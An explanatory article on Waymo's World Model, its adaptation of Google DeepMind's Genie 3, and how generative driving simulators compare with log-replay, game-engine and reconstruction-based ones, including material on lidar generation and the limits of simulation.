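# The Waymo World Model: from Genie 3 to a driving simulator, and how it compares with other driving world models

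## Why do self-driving companies build simulated worlds?

On 6 February 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced the Waymo World Model, software that generates the camera images and lidar readings a self-driving car would receive on a drive that never happened. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points.) Waymo (2026) describes it as an adaptation of Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the simulator to help its service expand into more markets.

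Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The company calls the sensors, computer and software that drive them the Waymo Driver. In any such system, the driving policy is the software that turns sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. A driving simulator replaces the real road. It gives the policy sensor data or a description of the traffic, receives the policy's decisions, and computes what happens next. Developers use simulators to train policies, compare software versions, and test situations too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a child running out in front of the car.

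### The long tail

Most driving is uneventful, so a fleet mostly collects data about routine situations. The situations that cause trouble form what engineers call the long tail, because there are very many kinds and each is very rare.

By the February announcement, Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. It would have met an event that occurs once in 10 million miles on average about 20 times. Twenty examples are usable, but if only one of them happened in heavy rain, the fleet has a single example for that condition. For an event that occurs once in 100 million miles, the expected count falls to two, and there is about a 14% chance that the fleet has never met it. At once in a billion miles, that chance is about 82%.

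Any one kind of rare event hardly affects the safety record, but together the many kinds do. Suppose there are a thousand kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles (the thousand is an invented figure, since nobody has counted them). The fleet would then meet one about every 10,000 miles. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, so they would have hundreds of these encounters weekly, most of them of a kind the fleet has seen only a handful of times.

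Each real encounter also tests only the software that was driving at the time. To test the next version on the same kind of event on real roads, the company would have to drive another 10 million miles, on average.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American policy institute RAND, worked out what this means for proving safety. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which stood at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a fatality. The probability of completing n miles is then Rⁿ, and the confidence C that n clean miles justify is

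C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.999999989, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the lowest estimate because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion miles.

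Waymo has since nearly reached the first of those distances, 275 million miles. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reported on 24 September that they had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Injuries are common enough for a statistically significant comparison, but Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for one on deaths. Passing 275 million miles would not change this much, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no deaths and a driver that stays the same throughout, whereas Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases.

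Real miles can show, after the fact, that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. The case for simulation is that real miles cannot show, in any reasonable time, whether next month's release will cope with a mattress falling off a lorry. Kalra and Paddock named simulation among the methods that would have to supplement test-driving, and warned that uncertainty would remain. A company also cannot add simulated miles to n, because the formula holds for miles on the roads where the car will drive. A simulated mile is evidence about those roads only to the extent that the car fails in simulation when it would fail in reality. Researchers call the mismatch between the two the sim-to-real gap.

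### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose a Waymo car is following its lane at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) when a car in the next lane cuts in ahead of it. The Waymo car starts to brake two seconds after the other car begins to move across. An engineer later replays a recording of the drive with newer software, which starts to brake after one second.

In open-loop simulation, the earlier braking has no effect on the software's input. The simulator replays the recorded camera images and lidar scans in their original order, so half a second after the command to brake, the software still receives data recorded by a car travelling at 15 metres a second. The engineer can only compare, moment by moment, what the new software commanded with what the recorded car did. The early braking counts as a deviation, even though it may well be the better driving.

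In closed-loop simulation, the simulated car carries out the command. If both versions brake at 3 metres per second squared, the tested car is 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after two seconds, 4.5 metres behind after three and 7.5 metres behind after four. The simulator has to generate what the sensors would pick up from each new position. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on the chipmaker's own simulator, describes a cycle in which the policy produces an action, the simulator updates the state of the scene, and the policy receives sensor data rendered from the updated state.

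The other drivers form a second loop. In the recording, the driver behind the Waymo car was reacting to a car that braked at two seconds. If the simulator replays that driver's path, the car behind may hit the tested car, and the simulator will record a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided. The driver cutting in might also have behaved differently with more room. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys traffic simulation methods and finds that popular platforms still move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories, which leaves out much of how real drivers vary and adapt. A simulator can therefore be closed-loop for the sensors but not for the traffic, or the reverse.

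### Four kinds of simulator

The simulators that need the least computing power leave out the sensors. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), which Waymo and Google DeepMind built for research, represents every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian as a box with a position, heading, speed and size. The boxes move over a map of lanes and road edges. Each run begins with one second of real traffic, taken from a collection of more than 100,000 nine-second recordings, and then software controls the boxes. Two boxes that overlap when viewed from above count as a collision. One graphics processor can compute a step for a scene with up to 128 road users in under a millisecond, which lets researchers train and test on very large amounts of driving.

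In the cut-in case, Waymax can make some of the surrounding traffic react to the tested car. Its built-in rule for other vehicles keeps each one on its recorded path but adjusts its speed to the vehicle directly in front, so the car behind brakes as it should. The car cutting in still follows its recorded line across the lane, however much room it has, unless the user supplies a better model of its behaviour. Waymax cannot show whether the tested car would have detected the other car with low sun in the cameras or spray on the lens. Fu and colleagues left sensors out on purpose, because they regard choosing a path as mainly a problem of behaviour, not perception. They also found that policies that learn by trial and error in the simulator can overfit to the simulated drivers, becoming good at dealing with those drivers' habits rather than with real traffic.

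Simulators with hand-built graphics also simulate the car's sensors. The best-known example is CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017), an open-source simulator built on the video-game engine Unreal Engine 4. Digital artists made everything in it from scratch. The first release had 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrian models and two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road. Users could choose among 18 combinations of light and weather, and the software randomly varied what pedestrians wore and carried. It simulated cameras and also supplied perfect readings of depth and object type, which no real car has. CARLA has since gained simulated lidar, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform for developing and comparing driving algorithms.

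A simulator of this kind can test the whole chain from camera image to steering wheel in a closed loop. It can also repeat a run exactly with only the rain changed, which is impossible on a real road. But it contains only what somebody has made. To put an elephant in the road, an artist has to model it and a programmer has to make it walk, and the long tail contains a great many other rare cases that need similar work. Even ordinary scenes take effort. *CARJAN* (2025), a paper on a tool for building CARLA scenarios, describes the usual method of scripting them as cumbersome and error-prone, with small mistakes that can crash the simulator without a clear explanation. The images also look like a video game, so a perception system trained on real photographs may fail on them for reasons unrelated to driving.

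A reconstruction-based simulator doesn't need artists because it rebuilds a real place in 3D from a recorded drive. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two dominant techniques. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores the scene in a neural network that returns a colour and a density for points along a line of sight. Adding up those colours, weighted by density, gives one pixel. 3D Gaussian splatting stores the scene as a huge number of soft blobs, each with its own position, shape and colour, and projects them onto the image. With either technique, a computer adjusts the stored scene until the rendered images match the camera images. The results can look close to photographs, and the distances in them come from a real street.

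Waymo had been working on simulation well before 2026. In 2020, SurfelGAN rebuilt recorded scenes from small textured discs and used a generative network to make the renderings look like camera images. In 2021, the company presented Simulation City, a broader simulation platform. In 2022, Block-NeRF combined many NeRFs to cover a San Francisco neighbourhood.

Reconstruction breaks down when the tested car leaves the recorded path, because the computer fits its stored scene only to views from where the cameras were, and a car's cameras travel down a street along one line. From nearly identical viewpoints, a small blob close by and a large blob further away produce the same pixels, so either one fits the recorded images. When the viewpoint shifts three metres sideways into the next lane, blobs at the wrong depth slide out of place, and solid surfaces smear or break up. For surfaces that no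 camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, the computer has no images to fit.

How much this matters depends on the manoeuvre. In the cut-in case, the car that brakes early stays in its lane. It reaches each point on the road later than the recorded car did, but the recorded cameras passed through the same points, so a reconstruction should render the street from there quite well. (The car cutting in is harder to render, because it was moving and the cameras caught it from only one position at each instant.) If the new software swerves or takes the next turning instead, the simulator has to show views that the cameras never captured. Waymo names this as the weakness of purely reconstructive methods, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* says much the same about scenes beyond the "captured corridor". Both companies have a generative alternative to promote, but Kong and colleagues, reviewing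 published methods of both kinds, also conclude that reconstructions work poorly when the viewpoint moves far from the recorded one.

Finally, a generative simulator does not need a recording of the scene. A learned model produces the sensor data, using patterns learned from a large body of video. It can fill in the far side of the van because its training data contained many vans. It can also add snow to the street, or a mattress tied to the roof of the car ahead, without an artist modelling either.

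However, the van a generative model produces is only plausible and may not match the one that was there. This does no harm in most tests, since any realistic van is a fair obstacle, but it would be a serious fault when working out how a particular collision happened. Generated scenes also have trouble staying consistent. Kong and colleagues list flicker, drifting geometry and objects that change their appearance or identity as recurring faults of long runs. If a car cutting in turns from a hatchback into a van halfway across the lane and the tested software then brakes too hard, it is difficult to tell whether the software or the simulation was at fault. Some newer systems combine the two approaches, using a generative model to repair a reconstruction where its data run out.

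### How a world model produces the next moment

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and Kong and colleagues complain about it. Some apply it to anything that generates video. They draw the line elsewhere: a generator that only synthesises images is not yet a world model, because a world model must capture how a scene changes in response to what an agent does. In the form that matters for driving, it is a learned model of this probability:

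p(next observation | past observations, actions, conditions)

The observations are camera images, lidar scans or both. The actions are the tested car's movements, expressed as steering and braking or as a path. The conditions are whatever else the user wants to fix, such as a sentence about the weather or a scene layout, meaning a structured description of lanes, signals and the positions of road users. (Some world models predict an internal summary of the next moment and never draw a picture. A simulator that has to feed a car's cameras needs the picture.)

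The formula gives a probability because the same past can lead to different futures. With the same history and the same braking, the driver who is cutting in might complete the move or pull back. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next moments, and each simulated run, or rollout, draws one of them at every step. A single good rollout shows only that the car handled one version of the event, so an engineer has to run many to find out how often it does.

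To simulate a whole drive, the simulator applies the formula repeatedly. It generates the next observation, passes it to the driving policy, adds the observation and the policy's action to the history, and generates again. This is autoregressive generation, in which each frame or group of frames is generated from those before it. Many video generators instead produce a whole clip at once, with early frames depending on later ones as well as the reverse. Such a clip may look better, but it can't be used in a closed loop, because the end of the clip already exists by the time the policy decides to brake. The drawback of autoregressive generation is that small errors can grow, which causes much of the drift in long rollouts. After the first few steps the model works mostly from its own output, so a slightly misplaced kerb in one frame becomes part of the input for the next.

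Most current systems use diffusion to produce the image, a step the formula leaves unspecified. In training, the computer adds a known amount of random noise to a real image, and a neural network estimates that noise. The computer compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. It repeats this over a vast number of images and at every level of noise, from faint to total. To generate an image, the computer starts with pure noise, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats until an image is left. The network receives the past frames, the car's action and the conditions along with the noisy image, so the result shows the same street from the car's position after an action such as braking.

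A simulator such as OmniDreams uses an outer loop to move forward in time and, within each step, an inner loop to remove noise. Each round of the inner loop requires another pass through a large network, which makes diffusion slow, and a car's cameras deliver dozens of frames a second. Generating frames in small groups reduces the computation. The single-camera version of OmniDreams produces eight at a time, which is about a quarter of a second of driving at 30 frames a second, the rate of its training video. During that time, a new command to brake cannot change the picture.

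## What is Genie 3, and what did it lack as a driving simulator?

Google DeepMind's Genie models turn a sentence or a picture into an environment that a person or an AI agent can move around in. DeepMind builds them largely to give agents an unlimited range of places to learn in, and it did not design Genie 3 for driving. A company that tests cars needs a narrower and much more exact model. DeepMind has published a full technical account only of Genie 1, so that account is the best source on how such a model learns to respond to actions.

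### How Genie 1 learned the controls from video

A world model normally learns from recordings that pair each frame with the action that produced it, but internet video doesn't include the actions. A clip of someone playing a 2D platform game, for example, shows the character jump but not the button the player pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way to infer the actions from the video alone. They collected 55 million 16-second clips of platform games and kept 6.8 million of them, about 30,000 hours of low-resolution video at ten frames a second.

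The model has three parts. The first, a video tokenizer, compresses each frame into a grid of numbers by replacing every small patch with one of 1,024 codes. A decoder can turn the grid back into a picture. Choosing one of 1,024 codes for each patch is easier than predicting the colour of every pixel.

The second part, the latent action model, supplies the missing buttons ("latent" means inferred, not observed). Its encoder receives the frames so far plus the next frame, and outputs one of eight codes. Its decoder receives the earlier frames and that code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. The code carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, but the decoder can already get the scenery from the earlier frames. Training therefore pushes the encoder to use the code for whatever those frames don't reveal, which in a platform game is mostly what the player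 did.

The third part, the dynamics model, predicts the codes of the next frame from the codes of earlier frames and the latent action. Training randomly hides at least half of the input codes and adjusts the network to make the correct codes more probable. The model generates a new frame by filling in the frame's codes over 25 passes.

After training, the researchers discarded the latent action model except for its list of eight codes. A player supplies a starting picture, then repeatedly picks a number from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model generates the next frame each time. The numbers are unlabeled, so the player has to work out what each one does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. They report that each number had a consistent effect across starting pictures.

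They also measured how much the actions mattered. They generated each clip twice, once with the actions inferred from a real video and once with random actions, and compared both with the real frame x:

Δ = PSNR(x, frame from inferred actions) − PSNR(x, frame from random actions)

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a score in decibels that rises as the squared error between two images falls. Four frames in, a 2.5-billion-parameter version scored 1.91 decibels higher with inferred actions than with random ones, so the random actions produced roughly 1.55 times the squared error. When the latent action model received compressed codes instead of raw pixels, that gap fell to 1.33 decibels. But the video became slightly more realistic by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones. FVD fell from 40.1 to 38.8, and lower is better.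 A model can therefore produce slightly better pictures while responding less to its controls, which is unacceptable in a driving simulator.

In another experiment, the team used the latent action model to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game, and trained a policy to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples of the expert's true actions to match the labels to button presses, the policy performed as well as one trained entirely on true actions, so the inferred actions corresponded to something a player could use.

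Genie 1 was far from a practical simulator. The full 11-billion-parameter model ran at about one frame a second and had a memory of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. Its way of learning actions is also a problem for driving, because the latent code captures the biggest unpredictable change in the picture, whoever caused it. In a dashcam video, that might be the car ahead braking. A carmaker can avoid this problem with its own recordings because its cars log what they did. DeepMind has not disclosed whether later Genie models still learn actions this way.

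### From Genie 2 to Genie 3

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to 3D scenes and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. It is an autoregressive diffusion model. An encoder compresses each frame, a large network generates the next compressed frame from the past ones and the latest key press, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples, which came from the full model, last 10 to 20 seconds. For real-time play, the team used distillation, training a faster model to reproduce the full model's output, but the pictures were worse.

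The outtakes include a garden where a ghost appears while the player does nothing. If an object appeared unprompted like this in a driving simulator, a lane-keeping test would become an emergency-braking test.

DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that it generates a world from a text prompt at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 24 frames a second, fast enough to explore live. The worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model has a visual memory of about one minute. The frame rate may vary a little. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives "a consistent 24 frames per second", while Google DeepMind's product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives 20 to 24.

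Users can also type instructions while the world is running to change the weather or add an object or character. DeepMind calls these promptable world events. A test engineer could use them to simulate the same street with a clear road in one run and a fallen tree in the next.

### Why long runs go wrong

Small errors build up in autoregressive generation, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter also acknowledge, and a minute of video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames. Errors that consistently go in one direction do far more damage than random errors of the same size. Suppose each new frame shifts a kerb sideways by one millimetre (an invented figure). If the shifts go left and right at random, they mostly cancel, and after a minute the kerb is typically about 38 millimetres (√1440) from where it started, which nobody would notice. If they all go the same way, it ends up 1.44 metres away, which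 could put it in the car's path. A misplaced kerb also makes the scene less like the video the model learned from, and a neural network's predictions tend to get worse on unfamiliar input.

Going back to a place is also hard because Genie 3 does not depend on an explicit 3D model. A game engine stores the position of every tree, as does a 3D reconstruction built with NeRF or Gaussian splatting, whereas Genie 3's consistency emerged from training. If the user turns round after 50 seconds, the model has to draw on the relevant parts of some 1,200 earlier frames and produce the same objects from a new angle. At 24 frames a second, it has about 42 milliseconds per frame on average, and the history keeps growing. Earlier systems often failed at this. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Decart's Oasis had trouble retaining the layout of the Minecraft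 levels it generated.

DeepMind's two durations for Genie 3 therefore describe different things. The world can look coherent for several minutes, but a detail that has been out of view for more than about a minute may come back changed. A car seldom returns to the same spot that soon, but it could when circling a block to find parking, since a 600-metre lap at 8 metres a second takes 75 seconds.

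Objects that disappear briefly are a more common problem on the road. A cyclist who passes behind a bus is out of sight for perhaps three seconds, well within Genie 3's memory. But the simulator has to predict the cyclist's hidden movement as well as remember what they looked like, so that they come out on the other side of the bus at a time that fits their earlier speed. DeepMind's example of consistency, a group of trees that look the same each time they come back into view, doesn't show this ability because trees stay in one place.

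### The test with SIMA

DeepMind has tested SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, in worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3. With Genie 2, researchers generated a forest scene with a red door and a blue door and told SIMA to open one or the other. With Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter generated a range of worlds and gave the agent several goals in each. SIMA received the frames and sent back navigation actions. Genie 3 received those actions but not the goal, so it could not adjust the world to help SIMA reach it.

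A driving simulator needs this same closed loop, with a driving policy in SIMA's place. The test shows that an agent can act in a generated world for long enough to pursue a goal. The announcement includes example runs but no success rate. It also lacks the comparison that matters for a car, between SIMA's behaviour in a generated world and its behaviour in an existing game or a real place.

### DeepMind's five limitations, on the road

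Genie 3's breadth made it attractive to a self-driving company, whose own fleet rarely records events such as tornadoes. Waymo, quoted in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, credits the model's "strong world knowledge" to training on an extremely large and diverse set of videos. Google DeepMind's product page also lists training autonomous vehicles as a possible use. But the August 2025 announcement named five limitations, which matter to very different degrees in a driving simulator.

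An agent in Genie 3 can directly perform only a narrow range of actions. A car needs only a few, since it steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driving simulator must reproduce them precisely. From 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in 37.5 metres, and one that brakes at 4 stops in about 28, so only the second stops in time for a pedestrian standing 33 metres ahead. A simulator that accepts "slow down" without an amount can't distinguish the two. One that accepts the amount must still move the camera exactly the right distance in every frame, and DeepMind has published no measurement of how accurately Genie 3 turns a command into a distance. Promptable events don't fill this gap because words are also imprecise, and "a car cuts in" could mean a gap of five metres or fifteen.

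DeepMind also describes accurate modelling of complex interactions between independent agents as an open research problem. This is probably the most serious of the five for driving, because driving consists largely of such interactions. At a junction without signals, each driver moves according to what the others seem about to do. In Genie 3, the user or agent controls one viewpoint and the model generates everybody else as part of the picture. The generated drivers may look right but behave wrongly, and better image quality would not expose the error. If they give way more readily than real drivers do, an aggressive driving policy will pass its tests and then cause trouble on the road.

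Genie 3 can't reproduce real locations with perfect geographic accuracy. An engineer who wants to know why cars hesitate at a particular junction needs its actual lanes, signals and sight lines. For a car that compares its sensor data with a stored map, the generated street wouldn't match the map, so the test would measure how the software copes with a wrong map.

Text in Genie 3's worlds is often legible only if the user included it in the prompt. Some road signs, such as stop signs, are still recognisable by their shape and colour. But speed limits of 25 and 35 differ by only one digit, and a temporary roadworks sign may contain only words. A tester could put the wording of one important sign in the prompt, but doing this for every sign along a route would make generating the street much less convenient.

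The last limitation, a few minutes of continuous interaction, matters least because most dangerous encounters are over in seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 2.7 kilometres in three minutes, which is enough for a cut-in or a blocked lane. A few minutes is too short for faults that develop over a whole taxi ride, such as a bad route choice that leaves the car stuck ten minutes later.

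A self-driving car also needs sensor data that Genie 3 did not provide. Genie 3 generates a single video, but self-driving cars usually have several cameras pointing in different directions. Running the model separately for each camera would produce videos of unrelated streets. The views have to match at every instant, so that a pedestrian who leaves one view enters the next at the same moment, with the same appearance and size.

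Lidar adds a stricter requirement because each reading measures a distance. A video can look convincing even if its distances are wrong, but to simulate lidar, the model has to generate specific distances that match the pictures from all the cameras. Ordinary internet video contains no laser measurements to learn this from, so Waymo had to add lidar to the simulator it built on Genie 3.

### Project Genie and Genie 4

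At first only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. Google opened it to a wider public on 29 January 2026, eight days before Waymo's announcement, through a web app called Project Genie. The app was available to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). This version was more limited than the one DeepMind had announced in August, with each world capped at 60 seconds and no promptable events. Rivas and colleagues also warned that worlds might not follow real physics and that characters sometimes responded late to the controls. In a test of emergency braking, a late response would lengthen the stopping distance, and the driving software would be marked down for a delay the simulator had caused.

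Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026, initially for selected testers. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes DeepMind staff who say the biggest advance is in simulating people, who move naturally and respond to their surroundings. The model also generates sound. Gemini Omni, a Google video generator, helps make the scenes look and behave realistically. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google reasoning model, breaks a requested event into steps and checks the incoming frames to see whether each step has happened. In a driving test, this check could catch runs in which a cyclist was supposed to fall off but didn't. Google opened the model to outside developers on 19 November. The resolution is still 720p, according to the company's announcement, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026).

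Press reports and DeepMind differ on how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) says the model keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) gives the same figure. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction and gives no separate figure for memory.

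"Double" makes sense only if Genie 3's limit was one minute. That matches its visual memory and the cap in Project Genie, but not the few minutes of interaction that DeepMind announced in 2025. Perhaps the model can run for two minutes and Google limits users to one, but DeepMind has not explained the difference. By DeepMind's own figures, Genie 4 sessions are shorter than those it announced for Genie 3.

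The Genie 4 page repeats four of the five earlier limitations almost word for word: interaction between agents, real locations, text and duration. It no longer lists the narrow range of actions, but it adds coherence. Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around the scene.

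*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects changes that viewers spotted in the official demonstrations. A castle tower goes from square to round within about eleven seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet, although the published prompt specifies a rider without one. These cases show that drift can begin well within a minute, but they come from a few clips that Google had shortened, so they can't show how often it happens. On a generated road, an equally small change could turn a green arrow into a full green light, which would change the rule the car has to follow.

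Genie 3 is the only version of Genie that Waymo has publicly connected with its simulator. Neither Waymo nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced that Waymo uses Genie 4. Google DeepMind's page for Genie 4 lists film-making, interactive learning, spatial design and robotics as possible uses, but does not mention Waymo or self-driving cars.

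## What did Waymo build on Genie 3?

The Waymo World Model generates the camera views and lidar scans that a Waymo car would record on a drive, whereas Genie 3 generates a single video. Almost everything public about the model comes from Waymo's announcement of 6 February 2026, a blog post of mostly short, captioned clips. Waymo does not appear to have published a technical paper.

The announcement is fairly specific about what engineers can put into the model and what they get out, but it covers the adaptation itself in a single sentence. Through "specialized post-training", Waymo writes, it is transferring Genie 3's knowledge "from 2D video into 3D lidar outputs unique to Waymo's hardware suite". (Post-training is further training that adapts a general model to a particular task or kind of data.)

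Waymo was already generating lidar two months before it introduced the Waymo World Model in February. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) showed recorded street scenes next to synthetic versions with both camera images and lidar. A text prompt set the weather and time of day, and a structured description controlled the road users and traffic lights. The Waymo World Model started from Genie 3, which also let Waymo generate scenes that none of its cars had recorded.

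It is hard to tell from the two posts how the old simulator relates to the new one. In December, Waymo wrote that its simulator and the software in its cars both derive from its own Waymo Foundation Model. In February, it wrote that it had built the World Model on Genie 3. Genie 3 may now do some of what the older simulator did, or Waymo may combine the two.

### DeepMind's part

The acknowledgements at the end of Waymo's announcement are the best evidence of who did what. Waymo credits 18 people with the key research, engineering and evaluation. It separately thanks 22 "partners from Google DeepMind" for "helpful discussions" and sharing "invaluable insights". These partners include Jack Parker-Holder, Shlomi Fruchter and Philip Ball, who worked on Genie.

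Some press reports describe a closer partnership. Bloomberg called the project a collaboration, which is fair, but the Ars Technica article *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* attributes the post-training to both Waymo and DeepMind. Waymo refers only to "our" post-training. DeepMind made the base model and gave advice. Its staff may have done more, but DeepMind does not appear to have published its own account of the work.

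### How a video model can learn to produce lidar

Waymo has not published its method for generating lidar. Other researchers have published methods, which may or may not resemble Waymo's.

A video model produces grids of pixels, while a lidar scan is a cloud of points in space. The usual way round this is to turn the scan into a picture called a range image. Each row stands for an angle up or down, each column for a compass direction around the car, and the value of each pixel is a distance instead of a colour. For a point at position (x, y, z) relative to the sensor, Ren, Lu and colleagues of NVIDIA give the conversion in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025):

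r = √(x² + y² + z²), φ = arctan2(y, x), θ = arcsin(z / r)

Here r is the distance, φ the direction around the car and θ the angle up or down. A point on a kerb 12 metres ahead, 5 metres to the left and 1.5 metres below the sensor is 13.1 metres away, 22.6 degrees to the left and 6.6 degrees down. If the image has 1,800 columns, each covers a fifth of a degree, so the point goes 113 columns to the left of straight ahead, and the pixel there gets the value 13.1.

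The conversion also works in reverse. *LiFi* (2026), a paper on generating lidar from camera images, points out that every pixel in a range image corresponds to one known laser direction, so a computer can use the sensor's calibration to turn a generated range image back into a 3D point cloud. The model therefore only has to learn to generate range images.

A real sensor complicates the conversion. Ren and colleagues found that the 128 lidar beams on NVIDIA's test cars are packed closely around the horizon and spread thinly towards the top and bottom. The beams also point in slightly different directions at any instant, which gives each column a zigzag shape. When the researchers ignored these details, false pixels appeared in the range images.

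The sensor also takes about a tenth of a second to sweep round, during which a car doing 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres. Recorded scans are usually corrected for this movement. Ren and colleagues had to reverse the correction, because a simulator has to produce the sensor's uncorrected measurements. All this ties a range image to one design of lidar, which is probably why Waymo describes its outputs as unique to its own hardware.

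Ren and colleagues then adapted a general NVIDIA video model in two stages. First they retrained its tokenizer, the part that compresses and restores pictures, to handle range images. They kept the network's design but repeated every row of the images four times to make the sparse scans easier to compress. Next they trained two generators, one that creates scans from a map with boxes for the road users, and another that creates a scan to match images from three cameras facing forward, rear left and rear right. The map-based generator also accepts a description of the weather. When the prompt describes rain, more laser pulses fail to return in the generated scan, as happens on real wet surfaces.

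Knowledge learned from video should carry over to lidar, because video contains information about distance. When a car drives past a parked van, the van moves across the picture faster than the wall behind it because it is closer. A model that draws this correctly must have learned something about relative distance, even without being given any measurements. Post-training would then mostly have to teach it to convert what it has learned into metres and a particular sensor's format. This would explain how a model could produce lidar for an elephant without any lidar recordings of one, though the distances could still be wrong.

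### Where generated lidar goes wrong

Small errors that look harmless in a photograph can matter a great deal in a range image. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres away, in front of a wall at 30 metres. If a camera model slightly blurs the pedestrian's outline, a few pixels blend the colours of the pedestrian and the wall. The same blur from a lidar model gives a few pixels a distance of around 20 metres, so the point cloud contains points in empty air that driving software could mistake for an obstacle.

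Missing measurements cause another problem. A pulse sent into the sky never comes back, and dark or wet surfaces may absorb one. The model needs a separate way to mark these pixels, because a missing return does not mean a distance of zero. *HelloWorld* (2026), a driving world model that generates lidar from seven camera views, added a signal for whether each pulse came back and penalised in-between depths during training. It also adopted a correction step from *L3DR* (2026), another paper on lidar generation. After the range image becomes a 3D cloud, another network moves each point slightly nearer or further along its laser beam, which reduces smeared edges and wavy walls.

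The lidar also has to match the cameras. *Apollo World* (2026), which cites the Waymo World Model as closely related work, warns that mismatched sensors can change what the driving software perceives and therefore what it does. If the camera images show a cyclist at 12 metres and the lidar puts the nearest object at 15 metres, a careful system may slow down because its sensors disagree, and the engineer learns nothing about how it handles cyclists.

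In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers post-trained their general Cosmos 3 model to generate up to 11 camera views and a lidar scan of the same scene together. Cameras and lidar run at different speeds, so the interactive version works in steps of 0.4 seconds, which covers 12 frames from each camera and four lidar sweeps. When the network removes noise from one sensor's data, it can use the other sensors' data from the preceding 0.4 seconds.

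When NVIDIA's team trained their model on all the sensors at once from the beginning, it learned slowly and did worst on lidar. They got better results by training on cameras and lidar separately for 60,000 updates, then together on two-second sequences, and finally on sequences of up to 13 seconds. In the joint training, they also weighted lidar errors twice as heavily as camera errors. Waymo started from a different model and may have had different problems, but NVIDIA's experience suggests that what Waymo describes in one sentence took a lot of work.

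*L3DR* describes a second family of methods, which don't use range images. They generate a solid 3D scene and then calculate where each laser pulse would hit it. The distances are automatically consistent because they all come from the same surfaces. *OmniGen* (2025) combines camera and lidar information in a shared view from above, on the grounds that range images are hard to merge with camera images. Both approaches add an explicit map or model of the space, which Genie 3 doesn't have. Generating range images requires less change to a video model, so they seem the more natural fit for Waymo, but this is a guess.

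### Three ways to steer a scene

Waymo's engineers can control the World Model through the car's driving actions, a scene layout and ordinary language.

Driving action control makes the scene respond to the simulated car's movements. In Waymo's example, its car gave way to somebody, and an engineer wants to know whether it could safely have gone first. The model generates what the sensors would have recorded if the car had gone first.

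The outcome of a "what if" test depends on how the other driver reacts as well as on the generated pictures. Waymo has not explained whether that driver keeps to the recorded path, whether the World Model generates a response, or whether a separate traffic model controls the driver.

Scene layout control lets an engineer change the lanes, set the traffic lights, and place other road users and decide how they behave. This is more precise than Genie 3's text prompts. For example, an engineer can make a car cut in exactly five metres ahead in one test and 15 metres ahead in the next. The generated car has to follow its assigned path closely for each test to use the intended gap. Waymo shows clips of the model following layouts but doesn't report an average error.

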